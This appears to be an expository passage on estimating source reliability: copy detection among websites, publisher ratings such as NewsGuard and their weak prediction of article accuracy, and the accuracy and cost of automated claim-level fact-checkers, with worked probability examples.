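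Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, measured how often the most common answer among websites is right. In 2011 they collected daily data on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites and on 1,200 flights from 38. They expected few errors, since mistakes about money and travel can have serious consequences. On the days they examined in detail, the most common answer was right 90.8 per cent of the time for stocks and 86.4 per cent for flights. When only 50 to 60 per cent of the websites agreed on a flight detail, the most common answer was right just half the time.

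In the stock data, 46 per cent of the conflicts the researchers examined arose because websites meant different things by the same label. One site's "dividend" covered a quarter and another's covered a year. Similarly, some flight sites gave the time of take-off as the departure time, while most gave the time the aircraft left the gate. A program that compares only the numbers will mark the minority sites wrong and lower their reliability scores. The researchers had a related difficulty in checking the stock data, because their right answers came from a vote among five well-known financial websites.

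Among the flight websites, the researchers found five groups that shared data. The two largest had five and four members, with average accuracies of only 71 and 53 per cent. When the researchers kept only one randomly chosen website from each group, the most common answer was right 92.7 per cent of the time, up from 86.4, so copying had caused nearly half the errors.

### How copies mislead, and how to find them

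Suppose three websites give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, so each answer has a likelihood ratio of 4. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the websites are independent, the combined odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 per cent. But if all three copied the answer from one source that is right 80 per cent of the time, they count as only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80 per cent.

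Truth discovery can make the mistake worse in the next round. If a program calculated that the shared answer was 98 per cent probable and judged the three websites on this question alone, it would raise its estimate of their accuracy to 98 per cent. It would then put the probability of the answer above 99.99 per cent, with no new evidence.

The same thing happens in the example of the computer scientists if two more databases copy source 3, one of them adding a mistake about Stonebraker. Source 3's wrong answers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy now get three of the five votes each. When the program rescores the sources, source 3 gets five out of five, while source 1, the only one with every answer right, gets two.

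Shared mistakes suggest that one source copied another. A question has one true answer and usually many false ones, so two independent sources will seldom pick the same false one. Matching answers alone don't prove copying, because accurate sources match whenever they are both right. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed using shared mistakes to detect copying, and their chapter in *Data Fusion* sets out the calculation.

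Suppose two sources are each right 80 per cent of the time, and every question has ten possible false answers. If the sources are independent, they give the same true answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the same false answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.004. If one copies 80 per cent of its answers from the other, these probabilities rise to 0.768 and about 0.161. A shared true answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while a shared false answer multiplies them by about 40. A question on which the sources differ divides the odds by 5.

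Once the program has estimated the probability of copying, it gives the copier's votes less weight instead of discarding them, since a copier may have found some answers for itself. It has to do this from the first round, because otherwise the copied errors may win the first vote, and the copiers will then appear to share only true answers.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested the method on author listings from 877 online bookshops, covering 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote found the right authors for 71 per cent of the 100. Weighting the shops by accuracy raised this to 79 per cent, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. The shops that others copied most were often large but not especially accurate, and a vote among them alone found the right authors for only 58 per cent.

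The calculation compares sources in pairs, so its running time grows quickly with the number of sources. On the bookshop data, the simple vote took 0.2 seconds and the full method about three minutes. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues put the usual slowdown at 10 to 100 times and developed faster algorithms. Knowledge-Based Trust did not account for copying, because nobody knew how to detect it across billions of sources.

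Copy detection can also mistake independent sources for copiers. Two financial websites that both define a dividend by the quarter may seem to be copying if most others define it by the year. Li and colleagues found that truth-discovery methods gave the right answer for about 96 per cent of items on average. They also found that no method was consistently best, and that poor estimates of trust or copying could make the results worse.

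### Whether one question should affect another

Truth discovery weighs a source's answer to one question partly by its answers to other questions. A critic might object that each claim should be judged on its own evidence. In *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, Singleton and Booth (2022) examine this choice with tools from voting theory. They state properties that a method might have and prove which of them a single method can satisfy together.

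In their example, four workers label two pictures. Only Sam and Tara (invented names) label the first picture, and they disagree. On the second, the two other workers give the same label as Tara, and Sam gives a different one. A simple vote leaves the first picture tied. Truth discovery favors Tara's label for it because more workers agreed with her on the second picture.

The critic's rule would forbid this, because it allows the ranking of the answers to a question to depend only on who gave which answer to that question. Singleton and Booth add two milder requirements. The names of the sources and answers must make no difference, and if an answer ranks at least level with another, gaining one more supporter must put it ahead. They prove that any method that meets all three conditions ranks the answers to each question by their number of supporters.

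The proof begins by deleting all the other questions, which by the critic's rule can't change the ranking. If two answers have the same number of supporters, swapping the answers along with their supporters changes nothing, so the answers must tie. If one has more, we can remove its extra supporters to produce a tie, then restore them one by one, and that answer is ahead after each one is restored.

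Counting supporters conflicts with coherence, Singleton and Booth's principle that sources with more believable claims should rank higher, as should claims with more trustworthy sources. Counting ties Tara's and Sam's labels for the first picture and ranks Tara's higher for the second, so coherence requires ranking Tara above Sam as a source. Her label for the first picture then has the more trustworthy source and should also rank above Sam's, which contradicts the tie. No method can satisfy coherence together with the other three conditions.

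So a designer whose only evidence is who said what must either count the sources on each side or let answers to other questions affect the result. The theorem does not apply to someone who can look at the picture, or at the council's minutes, because she has evidence about the claim itself. The theorem also does not determine which other questions should count, so a designer who accepts coherence still has to choose a reference class. If the first picture shows a galaxy and the second a dog, Tara's success with the dog may be irrelevant to whether she is right about the galaxy.

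Singleton and Booth propose a weaker rule, that the ranking of two claims must not depend on claims that no chain of shared sources or questions connects to them. A well-known algorithm called Sums violates even this rule. It sets a source's score to the sum of its claims' scores and a claim's score to the sum of its sources' scores, then divides by the highest score in each round. Suppose an unconnected group of ten websites all make the same 20 claims, while every other website makes at most ten claims, each with at most five supporters. The scores outside the group then at least halve in every round and converge to zero, which erases the differences between them. Knowledge-Based Trust averages the scores of a source's claims instead of adding them, so a source can't raise its score just by making more claims.

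The analysis assumes that sources don't copy each other or deliberately mislead. If sources do copy, even the requirement that an additional supporter should make a claim more believable becomes doubtful, because the new supporter may only be repeating an earlier one.

### Language models as readers

Language models have mainly changed how truth-discovery programs read text. Knowledge-Based Trust could use only claims that fitted its fixed form. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) have a language model answer a question separately from each source's documents. A source can be a website, a politician or a social media account. A second program rejects answers that the documents don't support, and a third groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018".

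Every source starts with a weight of 1. A weighted vote picks an answer to each test question, and each source's new reliability is the share of its answers that match. The vote is then repeated with the new reliabilities as weights. Answering "I don't know" doesn't lower a source's reliability. In one example, two sources say that a television series returned in November 2018 and one says November 2017. The program has estimated the reliability of the first two at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third at 0.89, so it correctly picks 2017. Such weights can also guide a chatbot's answers to users.

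Hwang and colleagues tested the estimates on claims by two politicians and posts by an account that shares breaking news. A language model judged each claim from up to 20 articles found through Google News, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of fact-checkers:

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
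| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| News account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, but the last column should be read against a simple baseline. Calling every post from the news account true would have been right 73.8 per cent of the time, so reading the articles added only about six points. The gain for politician B was much larger, from 60.6 to 93.2 per cent. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much had already been published about the politicians' claims, while few other sources had yet covered the breaking news. They expect the same problem with specialised topics. The actual figures for the politicians cover only the claims that PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, chose to examine, and these may be less reliable than the rest of what the politicians say.

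Using one language model to read every source creates a new kind of shared error. The model may misread several sources in the same way, or answer from what it learned in training, which makes the sources seem to agree. With Google's system, disagreements between extractors could reveal such mistakes. The check against the documents is meant to catch them here, but that program can also fail.

A language model could also supply the starting values, which made such a difference at Google, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sources had a correlation of 0.41 with existing ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Such ratings are better than treating all sources alike, but much less reliable than a set of known facts. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle conflicting documents, gives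 every document equal weight. In a small trial where a model first rated the documents' trustworthiness, the score on a test of truthful answers rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

The method Hwang and colleagues describe has no step for detecting copies. If 20 news sites rewrite the same press release, the language model will correctly classify their answers as having the same meaning, and the program will count them as 20 sources in agreement.

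## How well publisher ratings predict the accuracy of articles

Truth discovery estimates a publisher's reliability by comparing its answers with those of other publishers. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings many researchers use, instead have people read a site and judge it on much more than accuracy.

NewsGuard's analysts mark each site against nine criteria, which add up to 100 points. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives these weights:

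| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
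| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names the people who produce the content, with contact details or biographies | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none. The analyst asks the publisher to comment on any criterion the site may fail, and at least one senior editor and both chief executives review the result. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable.

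Two sites can score 60 for different reasons. One might lose 40 points for publishing falsehoods and gathering news irresponsibly. Another might report accurately but lose 40 points because it prints no corrections, mixes news with opinion, hides its owner and doesn't label its advertisements. NewsGuard looks for at least one correction a year, so the *Courier* could lose 12.5 points even if it was careful and had nothing to correct that year. The rule still makes some sense, because a newspaper that never prints a correction is more likely to have ignored its errors than to have made none.

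Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives more weight to proven errors. Failed fact checks from the past five years make up 40 per cent of its factual score, sourcing and transparency 25 per cent each, and one-sidedness 10 per cent. Reviewers count the failures without dividing by the number of articles, and sites with ten or more get the worst mark. A newspaper with ten uncorrected errors in 100,000 articles therefore gets the same mark on this part as a site with ten in 50. Reviewers must read at least five full stories and may read many more. If one story in five on a site were false, five stories picked at random would all be true about a third of the time.

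The website also publishes a credibility rating, which depends partly on politics. A "High" factual grade earns a site three points. The site gets three more if reviewers consider it among the least biased, but only one more if they place it on the left or right. Two equally accurate sites can therefore receive different credibility ratings.

### What agreement between raters shows

Despite these differences, raters mostly agree on which publishers are better. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, with 0.81 between NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They then filled in missing ratings statistically and combined the sets into one list of 11,520 domains. A single underlying scale accounted for 68 per cent of the variation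 in the completed data.

The raters agree less on where to separate good from bad. On a scale from 0 to 1, 80 per cent of the domains rated by one group of professional fact-checkers fell below 0.6, compared with 29 per cent of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. Part of the gap arises because the two rated different sites, but raters also disagree about some of the same sites. Common Dreams, for example, scored 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 with the fact-checkers.

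Raters can agree perfectly about publishers even when their ratings are a poor guide to single articles. For example, two newspapers might publish the same number of articles, with 95 per cent accurate in one and 85 per cent in the other. Two raters who knew these figures would agree completely, so their ratings would have a correlation of 1. But either rater's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.17 with the accuracy of individual articles, because most articles in both newspapers are accurate.

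Raters may also agree because they rely on the same evidence, such as the same fact checks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias common to all six sets of ratings would remain in the combined list. They also note that poor sites often reprint reports from good ones, such as the Associated Press.

### Comparing publisher labels with checked articles

Testing how well a publisher's rating predicts an article's accuracy requires checking articles individually. In *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018) did this indirectly. They trained a program on roughly 20,000 articles from eight sources, each labeled as trusted, satire, hoax or propaganda based on its publisher's reputation. They then ran the program on articles that people had checked one by one.

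One test used 1,380 articles about the 2016 American election that BuzzFeed journalists had rated for accuracy. The program's most common label was "hoax", even among the 1,090 articles rated mostly true. It did better on 145 articles on varied topics, found through the fact-checking site Snopes, and gave its hoax and propaganda labels more often to the false stories. These results show the limits of a program trained on publisher labels, which may have learned the publishers' style and favourite topics. They don't measure how often the labels are wrong.

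*Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Mergerson and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels directly. It used 1,000 articles from the first ten days of February 2018, with 250 each from left-leaning and right-leaning publishers that NewsGuard considered credible, and 250 each from left-leaning and right-leaning publishers that it didn't. Two doctoral students in journalism checked the articles' claims against fact-checking sites, official records and reputable newspapers. The team dropped articles that weren't about American politics, were politically neutral or couldn't be verified, which left 706. The main comparison excluded 44 of these, from CNN and NPR, because the team had classed both publishers as centrist.

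The paper reports totals for the remaining 662 articles and counts for each publisher, which together give this breakdown:

| Publisher's leaning | NewsGuard label | Articles | False or misleading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Credible | 139 | 16 | 12% |
| Left | Not credible | 210 | 68 | 32% |
| Right | Credible | 155 | 56 | 36% |
| Right | Not credible | 158 | 50 | 32% |
| Both | Credible | 294 | 72 | 24% |
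| Both | Not credible | 368 | 118 | 32% |

The publisher's label matched the article's in 340 cases, or 51 per cent. Co-author Lauren Feldman says in Rutgers University's *Rutgers Researchers Find Flaws in Using Source Reputation* that labelling articles by their source is as bad an idea as flipping a coin.

The match rate is a poor measure of how useful a rating is because it depends heavily on the mix of articles. More than half of the articles in this comparison came from publishers with a bad label, although most articles from such publishers were accurate. Calling every article accurate, regardless of publisher, would have given a match rate of 71 per cent.

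The match rate also depends on how the team defined "fake news". They counted an article as fake if it was mostly false or if it mixed truth and falsehood, and a single exaggerated major claim or a misleading headline was enough to make it a mixture. Of the 190 articles in this category, 169 were mixtures and only 21 were mostly false. Counting only the mostly false articles would have lowered the match rate. Even if publishers with a bad label had produced all 21, the labels would have matched only 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, because they would also have wrongly marked 347 other articles from the same publishers as fake.

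In this sample, a publisher's label gave very little information about whether an article was accurate. Of the articles from publishers with a bad label, 32 per cent were false or misleading, compared with 24 per cent of those from publishers with a good one. Learning that the publisher had a bad label would multiply the odds that an article was false or misleading by about 1.17.

The sample was also a hard test for the ratings, because nearly all the publishers in it were partisan. Those with good labels included Salon, National Review and News Busters, a conservative site that criticises the media. All 44 of the CNN and NPR articles were accurate, and including them would lower the share of credible publishers' articles that were false or misleading from 24 to 21 per cent. Ratings would probably be better at telling a news agency from a conspiracy site than one partisan site from another.

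The counts for individual publishers suggest that labelling publishers as simply credible or not credible was a bigger problem than scoring them. The share of false or misleading articles was 5 per cent at Salon, 11 per cent at Shareblue, 41 per cent at News Busters and 75 per cent at Palmer Report. The publisher's name was therefore a useful guide to accuracy, but the label hid much of this by counting Shareblue as not credible and News Busters as credible. Without Palmer Report and FrontPage Magazine, the publishers with a bad label would have had a lower share of false or misleading articles (19 per cent) than those with a good one. NewsGuard has since replaced its red and green marks, which divided sites at 60 points, with exact scores (*Note to Users*).

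Other researchers have had better results with publisher labels. Park and colleagues report that Sharma, Ferrara and Liu found publisher and article labels to be highly consistent in a study of Twitter posts. In *Construction of large scale misinformation labeled datasets from social media discourse*, the same three researchers use a publisher's rating as a first guess about a post, then train a model to correct the guesses that look wrong.

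### Disputes over political bias

According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, several right-of-centre critics have accused NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers and treating conservative outlets unfairly, which NewsGuard denies. Breitbart published several articles criticising the company after getting a poor rating.

Counting low ratings can't show whether a rater is politically biased. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists 1,231 right-leaning and 527 left-leaning sources with low credibility. The difference could come from the rater's bias or from there being more unreliable sites on the right. A better test would compare the accuracy of left-leaning and right-leaning publishers with the same rating.

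The Rutgers data allow a rough test of whether NewsGuard held conservative publishers to a higher standard. If it had, the conservative publishers that passed should have been more accurate than the liberal ones that passed. They were less accurate, with 36 per cent of their articles false or misleading, compared with 12 per cent for the liberal publishers. Among right-leaning publishers, NewsGuard's label didn't distinguish the more accurate from the less accurate.

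This is weak evidence that NewsGuard was fair. Just over half of the articles from right-leaning publishers with a good label came from News Busters alone. The people who checked the articles could also have shared any bias NewsGuard had. The team hid publishers' names from them when they judged an article's politics, but doesn't mention doing so when they judged its accuracy. It also used coverage in newspapers such as *The Washington Post* to check claims, and critics who think raters favour traditional newspapers would object to that.

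### New owners and new sites

Eldifrawi and colleagues studied the reverse, predicting a publisher's rating from its articles. Their system predicted the factual grades and also whether Media Bias/Fact Check gave a site low, medium or high credibility. Its credibility predictions were right for 88 per cent of sites when it gave recent articles more weight, and for 83 per cent when it didn't. The language model GPT-5.5, given up to five articles from each site, was right for 59 per cent.

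The ratings therefore reflect what sites publish. But a publisher's average accuracy can be clear from many articles and still be of little use in predicting whether any one article is accurate. A reader who checked 100 articles from each of the two imaginary newspapers would expect to find about 5 inaccurate ones from the better newspaper and 15 from the worse, and could usually tell from the counts which newspaper was better.

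A few articles are much less informative. The system rated Fox News highly credible because the dataset's only article from it was neutral and accurate. Another site, act.tv, had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025. The 2025 article counted for 71 per cent of the result, so when a language model wrongly classed it as factual, the site's rating went up. The system made no mistakes on sites with at least eight articles.

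Giving recent articles more weight is meant to account for drift, which is gradual or sudden change in a publisher's reliability. Suppose the *Courier* publishes the same number of articles each year. For five years all of them are accurate, then a new owner publishes only false ones for a year. A simple count would put the false share at 17 per cent, and the system's weighting by date would put it at 41 per cent. The weighted figure is much better, but it would still badly mislead a reader of the latest issue, in which every article is false.

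Human raters can react faster if they notice that a publisher has been sold. In 2019, News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work?* reported that NewsGuard updated its ratings every three months, or sooner after events such as a change of ownership. NewsGuard now says only that it updates them periodically. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter, cites evidence that the company's ratings are stable over time. This could be because publishers rarely change, or because raters are slow to update their ratings when publishers do change.

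New sites may have no rating to update. Eldifrawi and colleagues tested their system on 60 sites, using articles published after its language model was released. Half of the sites were also newer than the model. The system matched 92 per cent of the ratings, while GPT-5.5, relying on its training data, matched 56 per cent. The result is promising for sites that have published enough articles for the system to read.

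*A Data-Driven Approach to Supporting Fact-Checking and Mitigating Mis/Disinformation* predicts experts' ratings from features of the domain, with an average error of 0.12. Its most useful features were based on PageRank, a measure of popularity that had almost no relation to accuracy in Google's study of Knowledge-Based Trust. The two studies covered different kinds of website, so their results don't contradict each other. But few other sites link to a new site, so a method that relies on links may underrate it even if it is accurate.

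### When a publisher rating is good enough

The best argument for publisher ratings is that they apply to an article as soon as it appears, when most people are likely to read it. Professional fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post each day, and Nieman Lab notes that rating articles directly would probably be slow to cover new ones.

The share of links that publisher ratings cover depends on what people link to. NewsGuard rates more than 35,000 sources, which it says account for over 95 per cent of online engagement with news (*News Reliability Ratings*). However, *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) could match NewsGuard scores to only 16 per cent of the posts that contained links. Both figures can be right, since many links on a social network don't lead to news.

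Publisher ratings are especially useful for studying large numbers of posts. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* used them to compare seven social media platforms, mostly with posts from January 2024. Checking every linked article would have been impractical, and errors about individual articles matter less in a comparison of averages.

But a link to a poorly rated publisher may lead to an accurate article. If 80 per cent of one group's links and 20 per cent of another's go to publishers with a bad label, a researcher who counted those links as misinformation would conclude that the first group shared four times as much of it. At the rates in the Rutgers sample, about 31 per cent of the first group's articles and 26 per cent of the second's would be false or misleading. The ratings would correctly show which group shared more but greatly exaggerate the gap.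 They could even rank the groups in the wrong order if the first group tended to share the accurate stories from badly rated sites.

According to its *FAQ*, NewsGuard also maintains a database of specific false claims circulating online, which can be used to identify a falsehood on a site with a good score.

### Journals, papers and results

Scientists have a similar dispute about judging papers by the journals that publish them. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations in a given year to the papers it published in the previous two years. In 2012 a group of journal editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). They recommended that universities and funders not use the impact factor as a substitute for assessing the quality of individual papers or scientists.

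One of DORA's reasons is that citations vary widely within a journal. If nine papers get 2 citations each and a tenth gets 82, the average is 10, which describes none of them. A journal's average therefore can't replace reading the paper. The journal's name could still be a useful sign of careful review, since citations measure attention more than accuracy.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, introduced its RoB 2 tool in 2019 to assess the risk of bias in a single result of a randomised trial rather than in the whole trial. Reviewers consider how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, whether patients received the intended treatment, what data are missing, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they chose which result to report after seeing several.

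The risk of bias can differ between results in the same paper. Knowing which treatment they received may affect how much pain patients report, but it can hardly affect whether a register lists them as dead. A reviewer could therefore rate the risk of bias as low for the result on deaths and high for the result on pain. The rating describes the method, so a high-risk result may still be true. Rating each result separately is practical for a review of twenty trials, but it is harder for a newspaper, which may print more than twenty claims on a single page.

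## Checking claims one at a time

Software can check far more claims than a human reviewer, so scoring every claim on a page is becoming practical. A typical automated checker finds the checkable sentences, splits them into separate claims, restores any context lost in the split, fetches evidence, judges whether the evidence supports each claim, and combines the verdicts.

The *Courier*'s report on Mill Lane contains about six claims, including the day of the vote, the count and the cause of the outbreak. On its own, "the council voted on Tuesday" could refer to any council in any week, so the checker adds the name of the town and the date before searching for the minutes. If it finds support for five of the six claims, it might score the report at 83 per cent, even if the unsupported claim is the one about the cause of the outbreak, which matters most to readers.

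In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of percentage for text written by language models. They had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people, split each biography into short claims (26 to 41 on average), and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58 per cent of ChatGPT's claims and 71.5 per cent of those from Perplexity, which searches the web. About 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden.

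The freelancers cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built programs to do the checking. With the right program for each AI system, the estimated percentage came within two points of the freelancers' figure. But the program that judged single claims better was often worse at estimating the percentage, because most of its mistakes were passing unsupported claims, which pushed the estimate up. The other program made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out. A program can therefore estimate the percentage accurately and still be unreliable on individual claims.

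In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It sends several search queries for each claim and judges the claim from the short extracts in the results. Most later checkers were designed to split text into claims better, search less or read the evidence more thoroughly.

### Splitting a text without changing it

A checker can reach the right verdict based on irrelevant evidence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of an article that says a man called Miller "has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". A program might shorten this to "Miller has been described as an architect". It could then find a page about John Miller, who designs buildings, and mark the claim as supported.

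Lost context can also reverse a verdict. In another of their examples, John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only that he supports government regulation, a checker may find that he opposes regulation of AI or health care and call the claim false.

Some sentences are too vague to check. "They will update the policy next year" doesn't specify who, which policy, or which year. Metropolitansky and Larson's own program, Claimify, searches the surrounding text for these details. If readers would probably still disagree about the meaning, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This avoids checking the wrong claim but leaves some of the text unchecked.

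Claimify first removes anything that can't be verified, then resolves ambiguities, and then splits the sentence into claims. Given a sentence about the "iconic" American flag and its 50 stars, it should keep the claim about the stars and drop "iconic". Claimify's designers used 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to compare it with SAFE and with VeriScore, a checker that tries to extract only verifiable claims. All three programs used the same language model.

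| Method | Sentences correctly sorted into checkable and not | Details correctly kept or dropped | Claims that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 91.8% | 87.9% | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 65.0% | 74.6% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 79.0% | 64.7% | 99.2% |

SAFE's 65 per cent is barely better than treating every sentence as checkable, which would have scored 63. It extracted claims from nearly all the sentences that contained nothing to check. VeriScore missed about a third of the checkable sentences. Claimify did best overall, though its designers also designed the test. Lost context remained a problem even for Claimify. When the researchers added all the missing context to its claims and searched Google again, the verdict changed for 11.5 per cent of them, compared with 12.5 per cent for SAFE.

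It is also unclear how finely to split claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state but also implies that California exists. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting claims, cites evidence that splitting improves fact-checking and that too much splitting does harm.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complicated sentences. Its program maps the links between the people and things a sentence mentions. If the map is compact and in one piece, the program checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each link, then searches again for evidence on any it couldn't settle. Checking a sentence whole preserves context, but a single verdict on the *Courier*'s second sentence would not separate the number of patients from the cause of their illness.

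### Missing and outdated evidence

Perplexity's biography of the actor Kang Ji-hwan said that he had given money to charities. His Wikipedia page didn't mention this, so the claim was unsupported under FActScore's rules. But a short biography could easily leave out an actor's donations, so the omission is only weak evidence that he made none. An omission is stronger evidence when the source would normally mention the fact. Perplexity also listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's notable films, but her page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. If she had played a notable part, at least one of the pages would probably have mentioned it.

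A checker therefore needs separate verdicts for claims that the evidence contradicts and claims it doesn't settle. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, instructs its checker that "Failed acquisition is not contradiction." It also requires separate verdicts on whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the claim is true. Many published tests combine "contradicted" and "not enough evidence" under the label "unsupported", so a claim with that label isn't necessarily false.

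A checker can also make errors by ignoring dates. Suppose the *Courier* reports in May that the Mill Lane station supplies water to the east of the town, and the station closes in September. A checker that runs in October may find the closure notice and mark the claim false, although it was true when the paper printed it. That verdict is right for someone asking about the current supply, but it would unfairly damage the *Courier*'s record. The checker needs the dates of both the claim and the evidence. AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, includes each claim's publication date, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025).

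Finding the right pages is often harder than judging them. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine models on four sets of claims. Replacing the pages that the programs had found with evidence chosen by people raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. Bad evidence could be worse than none. On social-media claims about the climate, the most accurate program, at 62 per cent, never saw any evidence. It had presumably learned which wording tended to go with which verdicts, which would be little help with claims from elsewhere.

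In the AVeriTeC contest, a correct verdict earns credit only if the evidence behind it is good enough (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). One system had reached 75 per cent accuracy on AVeriTeC's development claims when only the verdict counted. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 0.33 on 1,000 new claims and took 54 seconds per claim (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025). The contest allowed only open models on modest hardware, so stronger systems might have done better. In a 2026 contest on claims that combine text with images, the winner scored 0.55 under a similar rule (Cao, Deng and colleagues, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, 2026).

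### The strongest checkers in 2026

In November 2026, Genstrata's GauntletScore had the highest published average on LLM-AggreFact, a standard test of the judging step. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.5 per cent balanced accuracy on 29,320 claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. The closest rival was 0.06 points behind, so the two are effectively tied. GauntletScore's results on the test's eleven parts ranged from 60 to 91 per cent.

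Two fast language models read every claim, and a slower one also reads it unless both are confident that the evidence supports it. The program starts at even odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each reading, limiting the effect of any one reading. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree. The test supplied the text for checking each claim, so the result doesn't measure how well the system finds evidence.

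Searching for each claim separately is also wasteful, since claims in the same text often need the same pages. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a small language model to group claims about the same subject. If the model is confident about a whole group, it judges the claims without searching. Otherwise it runs one search for the group and writes a short summary of the results, which it can use again for later claims. They compared it with older checkers on two tests, the second of which had human labels:

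| Checker | Searches per text | Unsupported claims passed, first test | Unsupported claims passed, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 57% | 47% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 42% | 36% |

EAVer had the best overall score of the four on both tests and needed far fewer searches. But it still approved more than a third of the unsupported claims, about as many as VeriFastScore, an older checker that searches sentence by sentence. A reader who treated its approval as proof would therefore accept many unsupported claims.

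Research reports are harder still to check, because the evidence for a claim may be spread across several scientific papers. The checker in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then queries each document in detail and repeats the process until it has enough evidence or reaches its budget. It judged 83.4 per cent of claims correctly at $1.16 per claim, and 87.2 per cent with a stronger language model. SAFE judged 55.9 per cent correctly and VeriScore 52.5 per cent. Both scored lower than a program that approved every claim would have, because roughly 60 per cent of the test claims were supported.

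A report with 300 claims would cost about $350 to check this way. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to 21 cents each, but accuracy fell to 76.3 per cent.

### What small error rates add up to

Suppose an article makes 20 claims, and a checker judges each with 95 per cent accuracy. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judgements are right is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

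So almost two-thirds of articles will get at least one wrong verdict. For 90 per cent of articles to have all 20 verdicts right, each verdict would have to be about 99.5 per cent likely to be correct. Errors may cluster, for example when several verdicts depend on the same bad page. More articles would then have no wrong verdicts, but the rest would each have more.

If a checker misjudges one claim in 20, the article's percentage changes by only five points. A checker can therefore be good enough to compare two language models over thousands of answers but still be poor at certifying a single article.

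The second calculation concerns the claims that a checker flags as false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and the checker is right 90 per cent of the time about both true and false claims. It flags 45 of the false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones, so the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{45}{45+95}\approx 0.32$$

About two-thirds of the flags are mistakes because false claims are rare, just as most reports of contaminated wells were wrong where contamination was rare. The checker is more useful for clearing claims than for rejecting them, because only 5 of the 860 claims it passes are false.

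Real checkers can do worse. In GauntletScore's test, the two fast models each passed about 89 per cent of supported claims and caught about 67 per cent of unsupported ones. If 50 claims in 1,000 were unsupported, such a model would correctly flag about 34 and wrongly flag about 105, so only about one flag in four would be right.

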